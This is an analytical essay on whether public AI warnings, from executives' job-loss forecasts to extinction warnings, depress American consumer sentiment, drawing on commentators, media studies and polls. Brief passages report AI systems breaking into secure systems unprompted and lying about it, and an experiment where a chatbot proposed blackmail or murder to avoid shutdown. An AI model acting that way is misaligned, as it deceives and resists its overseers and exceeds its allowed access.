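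Pulsenomics' *Is AI Weakening America's Animal Spirits?* comes closer to their view. "Animal spirits" is an old economists' term for the confidence that leads people to spend and invest. Pulsenomics, which surveys consumers, linked a growing fear of job loss to the spread of AI at work and noted that the media had widely reported that fear. If workplace AI itself worries people, they might be just as worried had nobody issued a forecast.

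Warnings about extinction don't imply an economic slump. The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias replied that the advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, including tips to buy Nvidia shares or take a job at Anthropic for the stock. People with this worry believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that it might kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. But most households probably don't reason like investors and hear only that something terrible may happen.

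### Shiller's essay

The New York Times published Shiller's essay on 22 June 2026 under the headline "This Doommaxxing Has Got to Stop". The Salt Lake Tribune ran the same text two days later as *We have to stop freaking out about A.I* (2026). Shiller is an emeritus professor at Yale who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2013. His book *Narrative Economics* is about how popular stories affect what people do with their money, and the essay applies that theory to AI.

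Shiller agrees that AI could lower employment, but he worries more about "the potency of the fear it is generating". He argues that stories about the future can affect whether people buy a big house, send a child to private school or have children at all. If millions of people make such choices expecting bad times, they may help cause them. His main historical evidence is the collapse of consumer spending in the Great Depression and a radio talk by Franklin Roosevelt that raised spending. He adds that fear of machines has recurred, from the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery to the "Automation Recession" of 1957 and 1958.

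Shiller writes that today's job market has slowed for many reasons, but "there are reports that fear of an A.I. apocalypse is worsening the freeze". He says the same reports find that this fear is contributing to record lows in consumer sentiment. He expects little help from Washington, since Donald Trump is "no Franklin Roosevelt". So he appeals to the Silicon Valley leaders who have promoted these stories. He reminds them that attention to their models' dangers may help sales now, but selling anything is harder in a recession.

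Shiller makes the full economic claim, that warnings cause fear, which lowers sentiment and then spending. Sacks and Huang stop much earlier in that chain. Shiller's claim about 2026 depends on those "reports", none of which he names. He doesn't say how much of the fall in sentiment they attribute to AI, or how anyone separated the effect of AI from that of petrol prices. The historical cases can at most make it believable that a frightening story about technology could have such an effect.

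Shiller's essay is also narrower than the phrase "A.I. apocalypse" suggests, since almost all its examples concern machines replacing workers. He mentions extinction only when he traces the idea of self-improving machines from the mathematician I.J. Good in 1965 to the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2005, and then to today's executives, whose warnings, he says, range from job losses to the end of humanity. He never separates these fears, and he doesn't mention the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI or any other advocacy group. A critic who quotes Shiller against those groups is applying an argument about company leaders' job forecasts to different people, who mostly warn about other things.

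Shiller's argument also applies to his own warning. He told readers of a national newspaper that fear could help to bring on a recession, which is itself a frightening economic story. He presumably thought it worth telling because readers and company leaders could do something about it, and people who warn about AI give the same reason for their warnings.

Some readers thought Shiller had his priorities wrong. In a sarcastic post, *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*, edroso imagined ordinary people replying that of course the loss of everyone's job didn't bother Shiller. That is a little unfair, since Shiller says plainly that AI may reduce employment. But his essay offers nothing to workers whose jobs really are at risk, and calmer news coverage would be little comfort to them.

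### Whether the message is the problem

In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, Paul Krugman (2026) disputes the idea that Americans dislike AI because it is badly described. He attributes that idea to Trump, who wants everyone to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The first reason Krugman mentions for the dislike is warnings about AI, which he says come from the industry itself, not from "left-wing cranks". He suspects that some of the warnings are hype for investors, but he also thinks fear is justified, because AI models have broken into supposedly secure systems unprompted and lied about it.

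Krugman's other reasons are economic. Employment in the official category that includes data centres has fallen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Business construction has been flat under Trump despite the investment boom. To explain this, Krugman cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that only about a third of the money for a large AI campus goes to the building and its power supply. The rest buys computing equipment, most of it from abroad. Krugman also argues that the investment has played a major part in pushing up interest rates.

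The jobs evidence is weaker than he suggests. He acknowledges that the employment category covers more than data centres. Construction could also have stayed flat despite a good deal of new data-centre work if the clean-energy projects of the Biden years were ending at the same time. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, expects the building programme to create nearly 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones. Bove, who reports those figures, also cites Brookings researchers who found that a data centre's local benefits shrink considerably once construction ends.

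Interest rates matter more for explaining gloom. A family that never reads an AI forecast still pays more for a mortgage or a car loan when rates rise. If Krugman is right about the cause, AI investment can make households feel worse about their finances even if no one warns them about AI. The frozen job market he described in his 2025 essay could do the same without AI, since he thought Trump's erratic policies were its likely cause.

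Some people inside the industry agree that better publicity won't be enough. Sebastian Caliri, a partner at the venture capital firm 8VC, wrote in December 2025 that people who can't afford a house don't care about competition with China. He told his colleagues to start showing ordinary people a reason to believe that AI would make them better off. *Silicon Valley’s tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (Goldman, 2025) called public scepticism "a rational response", given how much is at stake and how few answers people have had about jobs, costs and who benefits.

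AI products have hundreds of millions of users, so the public has gained something from them, but Goldman noticed plenty of anxiety among those same users. The executives seem to know this. Several told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI but didn't know how to offer a more hopeful message while the technology's most visible achievements were writing code and doing tasks that people do for a living.

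### Newport's choice

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, also wants AI companies to stop frightening people, but for a different reason from Shiller's. He was responding to Anthropic's June 2026 report "When AI Builds Itself", on the possibility that AI systems would soon design their own successors. Anthropic said that people might lose control of such systems and that the world should slow down if it could, but indicated that it would keep going as long as less cautious companies did. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport compared this to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that nothing could be done about it.

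Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they should stop building them at once and lobby to make everyone else stop. If they don't believe it, he says, they are exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He calls their conduct "monstrous" in either case.

A third position open to the companies, which Amodei has taken, is that the danger is real, that others will build the technology regardless, and that a careful company at the front makes a disaster less likely. Newport answers that another person's bad behaviour doesn't entitle anyone to do the same. He recalls that biotechnology companies in the 1990s lobbied for limits on genetic engineering instead of racing to clone humans. Amodei has called for regulation and independent safety evaluators, so he has done part of what Newport asks while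 continuing to build. Whether that is defensible depends on whether Anthropic's presence makes its competitors safer, which is hard to check and which Anthropic's shareholders have a financial interest in believing.

Newport's argument doesn't support the claim about economic gloom. He names a harm to mental health and thinks this harm has "arguably outweighed" the benefits of AI so far, though he cites no measurement of it. He also doesn't recommend silence in general. A company that took his first option would have to persuade governments and the public that AI was dangerous enough to stop, probably more loudly than Anthropic does now. Scientists and campaigners who don't build AI don't face this choice.

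A reader commenting on *Dear AI Companies*, the version of the argument on Newport's blog, compared the AI companies with oil companies in the 1970s, which knew their product was dangerous and hid it. Another reader thought the comparison far-fetched because the AI companies are doing the opposite. That difference is a reason to be careful about telling them to talk like any other consumer business, since the public was not better off for the oil companies hiding the danger.

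### Whether economic harm is a reason to stay silent

Even if Shiller is right that fear of AI makes people spend less, anyone who concludes that the warnings should stop is assuming that they do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how valuable the warnings are to the people who hear them.

A true warning can be very useful. When a factory owner announces that the plant will close next spring, the workers stop eating out and the town's restaurants lose business. Few people would say the owner should therefore keep the closure secret. The warning lets workers look for other jobs and avoid taking on mortgages they won't be able to pay, and their caution with money is one of its benefits. American law requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, even though the notice is bound to depress the people who receive it.

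The case for silence is much stronger when a warning is false or exaggerated, because it harms the people who hear it without helping them. Job forecasts are obvious examples. Roytburg (2026), in *AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, recalled that Amodei had said AI could erase half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, had expected AI to take over most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Both later moved their dates back. A student who gave up an accounting degree because of Suleyman's forecast would have good reason to complain.

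So far the data give little support to the more alarming forecasts. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI. *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI*, an economist's article in The National Memo, contrasts the double-digit unemployment that technology magnates predict with the weak correlations economists have found between AI use and poor hiring. These findings don't refute forecasts about the next five years, but they are a good reason for company leaders to state such forecasts with less confidence and to publicise a correction as widely as the original.

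Shiller's theory also implies that job-loss warnings can help cause the losses they predict. If frightened households cut their spending and employers then lay people off, the forecast will look correct even though fear caused some of the layoffs. A false rumour that a bank is failing can bring the bank down in the same way. Such a warning should therefore be judged by whether the job losses would have happened if nobody had predicted them, which is very hard to establish afterwards. By contrast, if an extinction warning persuades governments to act and they prevent a catastrophe, the people who gave the warning look foolish.

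For the same reason, it is harder to say when an extinction warning is exaggerated. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening usually won't happen, so its absence doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Huang complained that Hinton's figure wasn't "grounded on science", and Hinton had told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". Huang's own figure, a 0% chance that the world ends by 2030, is also a guess. When nobody can calculate the probability, an honest warning includes that fact, but many public statements leave it out.

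Defenders of extinction warnings can reply that the stakes outweigh almost any effect on consumer sentiment. If public pressure reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 340,000 lives on average in the United States alone, which makes a modest fall in restaurant spending look trivial. But the tenth of a point is an invented figure, and the same kind of calculation can justify any warning, even a baseless one, if the disaster is large enough. The argument works only for people who have some reason to think the danger is real and their warning will reduce it.

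It also matters whether the audience can do anything about the danger. A legislator who hears about uncontrolled AI can vote for safety tests. A retired couple can write to the legislator, but beyond that they may only be able to worry. Newport calls what they receive "unresolvable doom". This is a reason to tell people what they could do, and perhaps to put more effort into reaching officials. It isn't much of a reason to avoid warning the public, since elected officials seldom act on something their voters have never heard of.

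Economic officials also discuss gloomy possibilities in public. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, opened the November conference at which Andreessen spoke by describing three scenarios that his staff had begun to study. In one of them, automation pushes unemployment up, and in another, AI disappoints, share prices fall and the economy slows. Lichtenberg reported both. If possible harm to confidence were enough to rule out a warning, Warsh should have kept these to himself. He presented them as illustrations alongside a hopeful scenario, which is probably why they caused no panic.

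Most people in this argument have something to gain from its outcome. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down, and Andreessen's firm raised more than $15 billion for new investments in January. The Fed's web page for his task force lists no ethics or recusal terms, according to Lichtenberg. AI companies can also gain from warnings, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said the frightening talk was "part fundraising" and probably partly ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives think it reflects real concern. A frightening message also brings safety groups the public attention and donations they need. Shiller sells only books, but he has spent years arguing that stories move economies, and a recession caused by fear of AI would strongly support his argument.

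## Which warnings reach the public, and who issues them

The best-known forecasts that AI will cause mass unemployment come from people who build or sell it. Safety groups talk mainly about losing control of AI, and their own channels reach far fewer people. But the most widely seen warning of 2026 was about extinction and came from a researcher who had just left an AI company.

### The executives' job forecasts

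In a much-quoted forecast, Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He wanted to push the government and other AI companies to prepare, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of a model. In the scenario he described, a fifth of people have no job even though the economy grows at 10% a year and cancer has a cure. That September, he said in Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) that the outcome was uncertain but likely enough for Anthropic to feel "a need to warn the world".

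Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay that also covered wider dangers from AI. Headlines focused on the jobs figure, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Amodei's later statements were more mixed. In May 2026, speaking in New York beside the head of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that total demand for something can rise when it becomes cheaper to use. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill the worker's day. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause severe disruption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that Amodei had softened his tone either because he had changed his mind or because the old message had become a political liability.

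A month later he was gloomier again, suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". According to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted policymakers and companies to have time to adapt. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from the same period, offers plans for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level, but does not commit the company to any of them.

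Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's model. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. The headline *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) goes too far, because Amodei's range of dates runs to 2030. Still, the earliest date in that range passed in May 2026, when unemployment was 4.3%.

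Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a much shorter timeline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times to expect "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". He said most work done at a computer would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, including accounting, law, marketing and project management. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported the forecast alongside Suleyman's plans for Microsoft to build superintelligence and his promise that designing an AI model would become as easy as making a podcast. The forecast frightened office workers, but it also promoted Microsoft's own product.

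In June Suleyman drew a "very important distinction" between tasks and jobs, according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*. He had said "tasks" in February. The distinction matters because an employer may keep staff and give them different work, though it offers limited comfort to a bookkeeper whose job consists largely of the tasks he listed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that by December Suleyman was predicting that models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. He had therefore kept most of his forecast about the technology but withdrawn what many people had taken it to mean for employment.

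These forecasts also changed as others retold them. Angelo's headline changed Suleyman's prediction about tasks into one about "all white-collar work". Mousicos (2026) wrote in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* that Amodei had said AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, when he had said half of the entry-level ones. In May, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a complaint that Suleyman's February prediction was getting "another run" in the business press. A reader who saw the prediction then might reasonably have thought a second expert had reached the same conclusion.

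Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said his "intuitions were just off". People outside the AI industry also issue job-loss warnings. Jim Farley, who runs Ford, predicted that AI would halve white-collar jobs in the United States. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, told Axios that the issue would be important in the 2028 election. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, included severe job losses among three scenarios. In July more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures called for action on the disruption AI might cause. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, thought it likely that AI would displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

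### Company leaders who are also safety advocates

Amodei is hard to classify in a count of who frightens the public. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has called for regulation, as safety advocates typically do. He also runs a company that sells the technology, which is partly why reporters quote his job forecasts. Critics can therefore attribute his job-loss forecast, the most famous of recent years, to AI safety advocates or to the industry, depending on whether they count him as a "doomer" or an executive.

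Neither choice is quite satisfactory. Early money from the safety movement's donors helped create the company whose leader gives these warnings. But PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aren't responsible for what he says, and some people in the movement worry about being too close to the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "a real risk" of many AI safety advocates being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

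AI company employees below the chief executives have also raised concerns. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, among them Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Silencing extinction warnings would mean silencing many of the people building the systems, as well as the nonprofits.

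Classifying each statement by what it predicts and by the speaker's role is therefore more useful. Amodei's figure for entry-level jobs is a job-loss warning from a company leader, whatever else he believes. Many people hear such forecasts together with extinction warnings. Rida Rahim, a computer science student in New York, said in Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* that young people face constant headlines about lost jobs, destabilised industries and existential risk while being told to learn AI tools to stay competitive.

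### Three warnings that spread in 2026

Matt Shumer, a technology entrepreneur and investor, published "Something Big Is Happening" in February. He argued that AI would soon do much of the work of lawyers, wealth managers and other professionals, and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. He advised readers to practise with AI for an hour a day. The essay drew more than 80 million views on X, according to a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson that Advisor Perspectives carried. Olson found no hard data in the 4,783-word essay showing that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work. The essay relied on anecdotes, such as one about Shumer leaving his laptop and returning to finished code.

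Shumer warned about jobs, and he wasn't speaking for a safety group. His warning reached people who had other reasons to worry. Investors were selling shares in software and finance companies because new AI products seemed able to replace what those companies sold, and many readers had just tried the new products. A bleak scenario from Citrini Research circulated widely in the same period.

The safety groups' campaign was smaller and more deliberate. In April the Inquirer reported that they were recruiting people with large audiences on YouTube and TikTok. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI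 Doc*, a documentary that features the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, had 5.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

Most of this campaign concerned extinction or loss of control, though some sponsored videos explained how researchers measure AI progress and never mentioned the end of the world. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its dozen or so creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs. So a small part of what people hear about job loss comes from safety advocates, or at least from creators they support.

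Critics also have a fair complaint about how the campaign presents its warnings. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, posted one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objects that reporters rarely mention the wealthy donors behind such efforts. Viewers should know who paid for a video, although they can't tell from that whether its claims are true.

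Jacob Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience than the whole campaign. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning because both companies were "gambling with our lives", and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026).

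This warning was about extinction and made no forecast about employment. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making the company sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this confirmation from a current employee more shocking than the resignation.

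View counts exaggerate how many people take in a warning. A view on X means the post appeared on someone's screen. One person can produce several views, many people scroll past, and a large share of users live outside the United States. Someone who watches a ten-minute YouTube video probably absorbs more than someone who sees a post on X. Even so, the gap between 150 million and 1.8 million views is too wide for these differences to reverse the ranking.

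Coxon's message was not new. Jan Leike's similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million in two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference in reach partly to the audience. Opposition to data centres became a majority view between February and September, and many people were worried about their electricity bills. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can begin with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as readily as a false one.

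If Lichtenberg is right about the audience, the public's mood helps determine which warnings become famous. Coxon's post could then coincide with public gloom without causing it. The post could not have caused the record low in the Michigan index, which came in May, four months before he resigned.

### What news coverage of AI contains

Researchers study press coverage through content analysis, sorting articles into categories by hand or by computer and counting them. The results suggest that extinction has been a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of coverage in 27 countries, found the greatest emphasis on existential threats in Europe and the Middle East, where the share was 9.0%. The North American share was therefore lower. In another region, existential risks accounted for 6.7%, compared with 50.9% for societal risks and 32.9% for risks to legal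 and other rights. These figures overlap because one article can raise several dangers, and the broad "societal" heading doesn't show how much of the coverage was about jobs.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a small Swedish study, sorted 74 articles by hand according to their main subject. Sixteen were about ethics, nine about risk, including the risk to humanity's survival, and five about the labour market. The sample is too small to support precise percentages, and Sweden may not resemble the United States. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which sorted articles using a list of risks developed at MIT, found that countries differed significantly in how often they covered every kind of risk except privacy and security.

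Studies of the tone of AI coverage have mostly found it favourable or cautious. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations" of AI and a tendency to treat it as an economic story. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that, of 498 Danish articles from 2025 about AI in companies, 47% were positive and 32% were neutral, so at most about a fifth were negative. Business articles are likely to be more positive than AI coverage in general, because companies seldom show reporters tools that failed.

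*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined AI coverage in three leading US daily newspapers. It found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. These findings are some evidence against the idea that elite newspapers have constantly warned readers of doom.

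Coverage may have become warier as AI spread, but these studies can't establish a trend because they cover different countries and use different categories. One covers three American newspapers, for example, while another reviews worldwide research. The older studies also include years when AI was in the news much less. One of the newest samples, the 6,006 articles in CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), stops in June 2026, before Coxon resigned, and the share of coverage about extinction may well have risen since then. Newspaper coverage also leaves out much of what people see on X, YouTube and TikTok, where all three of the year's prominent warnings spread.

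Automatic counts of AI dangers need particular care because they could rise when people issue more warnings, even if AI systems do no more damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of harmful or potentially harmful events involving AI. It logged Suleyman's forecast in *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026) and later Coxon's resignation in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Both entries record what a person said.

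### The tone of economic news and the mood of households

Economists have a separate way to measure whether economic news is gloomy. *Measuring News Sentiment* (Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson, 2017) tests computer methods for scoring economic and financial newspaper articles published between 1980 and 2015 against people's ratings of a sample, from negative to positive. The methods rely on lexicons, which are lists of words with scores attached, so that "recession" lowers an article's score and "growth" raises it. Combining several lexicons improved accuracy, as did allowing for negation in phrases such as "not strong".

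The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco uses this work to produce its Daily News Sentiment Index, a moving average of article scores that gives older articles less weight. On 14 December 2025 the index stood at 0.008, according to CEIC's *United States Daily News Sentiment Index*. Its median since 1980 was −0.156, and its lowest value was −0.666, in May 2020. Economic news was therefore somewhat more positive than usual at the end of a year in which Krugman tried to explain why Americans felt so bad. This suggests that people can be gloomy even when economic news is more positive than usual, though a single reading from before the warnings of 2026 can't show what effect those warnings had.

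The index is also poor at detecting extinction warnings because it measures economic news, which would normally include an article about layoffs at a bank but could easily exclude one about whether machines might kill everyone. It would also miss TikTok videos on either subject.

Shapiro and his colleagues found that the tone of the news helps to predict changes in surveys of consumer sentiment. Some gloomy articles probably do make readers gloomy, but the news could predict the surveys simply because it reports the same events sooner. Newspapers appear every day, while the Michigan index comes out monthly, according to the San Francisco Fed's *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19*.

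The news and survey measures also have much the same causes. Economic articles mostly report particular events, whereas surveys ask people about their attitudes and expectations, as the San Francisco Fed (2017) explained, but the same event can affect both. When petrol prices jump, newspapers print bleak stories, and drivers feel poorer whether or not they read them. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a large insurer replaces half its claims staff with software. Reporters quote Amodei's forecast in their articles about it, the dismissed workers give gloomy answers to a survey, and their friends start to worry. Coverage of the warning and public gloom would then increase together, mainly because of the insurer's decision.

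## What surveys show people believe about AI

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and about half say they are more concerned than excited about AI. Both views were common before the best-known warnings of 2025 and 2026. Since then, the share who expect fewer jobs has grown, while general concern about AI has hardly changed.

### Concern since before ChatGPT

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since November 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned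 halved from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and early August 2023. In those months millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. The Future of Life Institute's open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction also appeared then, so either chatbot use or the warnings could explain the rise. Pew Research Center (2026) reworded the question after the 2021 survey, but that doesn't explain the rise, because the first answers to the new version were almost the same as before.

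Concern then stayed level through Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and Matt Shumer's essay. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a recent wave of warnings has turned the public against AI, although the June survey predates Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. The level average also hides opposite trends by age. The mainly concerned share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Either Amodei's forecast or a shortage of entry-level jobs could explain the rise among young adults, since both would frighten them most.

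People are less negative about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Over the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 40% a negative one, and 31% equal amounts of both. For themselves, 23% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one. The contrast was sharper in an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), where 57% called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally. Some of the hostility may therefore come from what people hear about AI rather than what it has done to them. They hear warnings, but also stories about fake videos and cheating students.

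### Expected effects on jobs

In March 2026 Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone and asked whether advances in AI were likely to decrease the number of job opportunities, increase it, or make little difference. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% expected a decrease, up from 56% in April 2025. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found that the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The increase is almost certainly real, because three organisations found the same trend using different questions.

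The size of the rise is less certain, since Quinnipiac found an increase of 14 points in 11 months and Gallup only six in a year. Gallup's figure had also been 75% before it dipped in 2025. By that measure, about three-quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs when Amodei gave his forecast in May 2025. Even in 2021, as McClain and Park point out, people who were worried about AI gave job loss as one of their main reasons. The executives' forecasts can't have created the belief, though they may have persuaded some of the remaining doubters.

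Pulsenomics surveys also provide some evidence about who became pessimistic. Every November since 2019, the company has asked whether new technologies tend to create or destroy jobs. More people said "create" until 2023. Optimism then weakened sharply, and in November 2025 "destroy" came out ahead for the first time, among 1,602 respondents. People with high incomes and more education still thought that technology created jobs on balance, while people with lower incomes or less education were more worried. The executives had mostly warned about office work, so if their forecasts were driving the change, one might have expected the better-paid and more educated to be more worried.

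Quinnipiac found almost no difference by type of work, with 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expecting fewer job opportunities. The question was about the whole country, so far fewer in either group may have feared for their own jobs. But manual workers also have their own fears, which have little to do with forecasts about office jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern was job loss, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

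### Growth without jobs

The Axios-CivicScience index, which Berkowitz introduced in October 2026, is the clearest evidence that Americans distinguish economic growth from employment. Only two of its six measures, jobs and growth, are about the economy, so the overall score of 41.8 out of 100 reflects approval of AI more than economic pessimism.

Growth was the only one of the six on which positive answers exceeded negative ones. The balance of answers on jobs was 40.4 points lower. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents must have been more favourable about growth than about jobs. That minimum assumes that all of them were positive about growth and negative about jobs. Someone who was neutral on one of the two would add only half as much to the gap, so the true share could be much higher.

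Berkowitz interprets the gap as a difference between the collective effects people expect from AI and the effects they expect on individuals. But the number of jobs in the country is a collective effect too. A simpler interpretation is that people expect companies to produce more with fewer workers, which is roughly what Amodei predicted. This view is coherent, and people who hold it are neither simply optimistic nor simply gloomy about the economy.

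Other pollsters found less optimism when they asked about "the economy" instead of growth. YouGov (2026) asked about it in a February poll for the Economist. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News survey of voters from April. *AI Topline* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) gives the answers of 1,330 adults who were asked about the next ten years.

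| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Positive minus negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz | October | Whether AI will bring faster economic growth | +10 |
| Balara | April | AI's effect on the national economy | −15 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | AI's effect on the overall US economy | −19 |
| YouGov | February | AI's effect on the economy | −29 |

Opinion may have improved between the spring and October, when growth was faster, but the difference in wording probably matters more. "Growth" means total output, whereas "the economy" brings to mind jobs, bills and who gets the money. On that broader question, dislike of AI and economic pessimism do overlap.

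Disliking AI and being pessimistic about the economy are related but not the same. An American who dislikes AI is likely to expect fewer jobs, and quite likely to think the economy will be worse because of AI, but may still expect output to grow. Of these views, fear about jobs could most easily affect consumer sentiment, but the surveys cover different time periods. Gallup asked about ten years and Pew about 20, while the Michigan survey's questions about the future cover the next one or five years. Someone who expects AI to replace many workers by 2046 can consistently expect a good economy in 2027. YouGov also found no significant change in opinions of AI's effect on the economy between September 2025 and February 2026, a period that included the publication of Amodei's long essay.

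### How extinction compares with other worries

In the ABC News poll in October, adults rated how great a risk the growth of AI posed in several respects. Hacking of secure computer systems ranked highest, with 73% calling it a high risk, followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), and greater inequality (54%). Extinction ranked lowest at 33%, which is still far too many adults to call a fringe.

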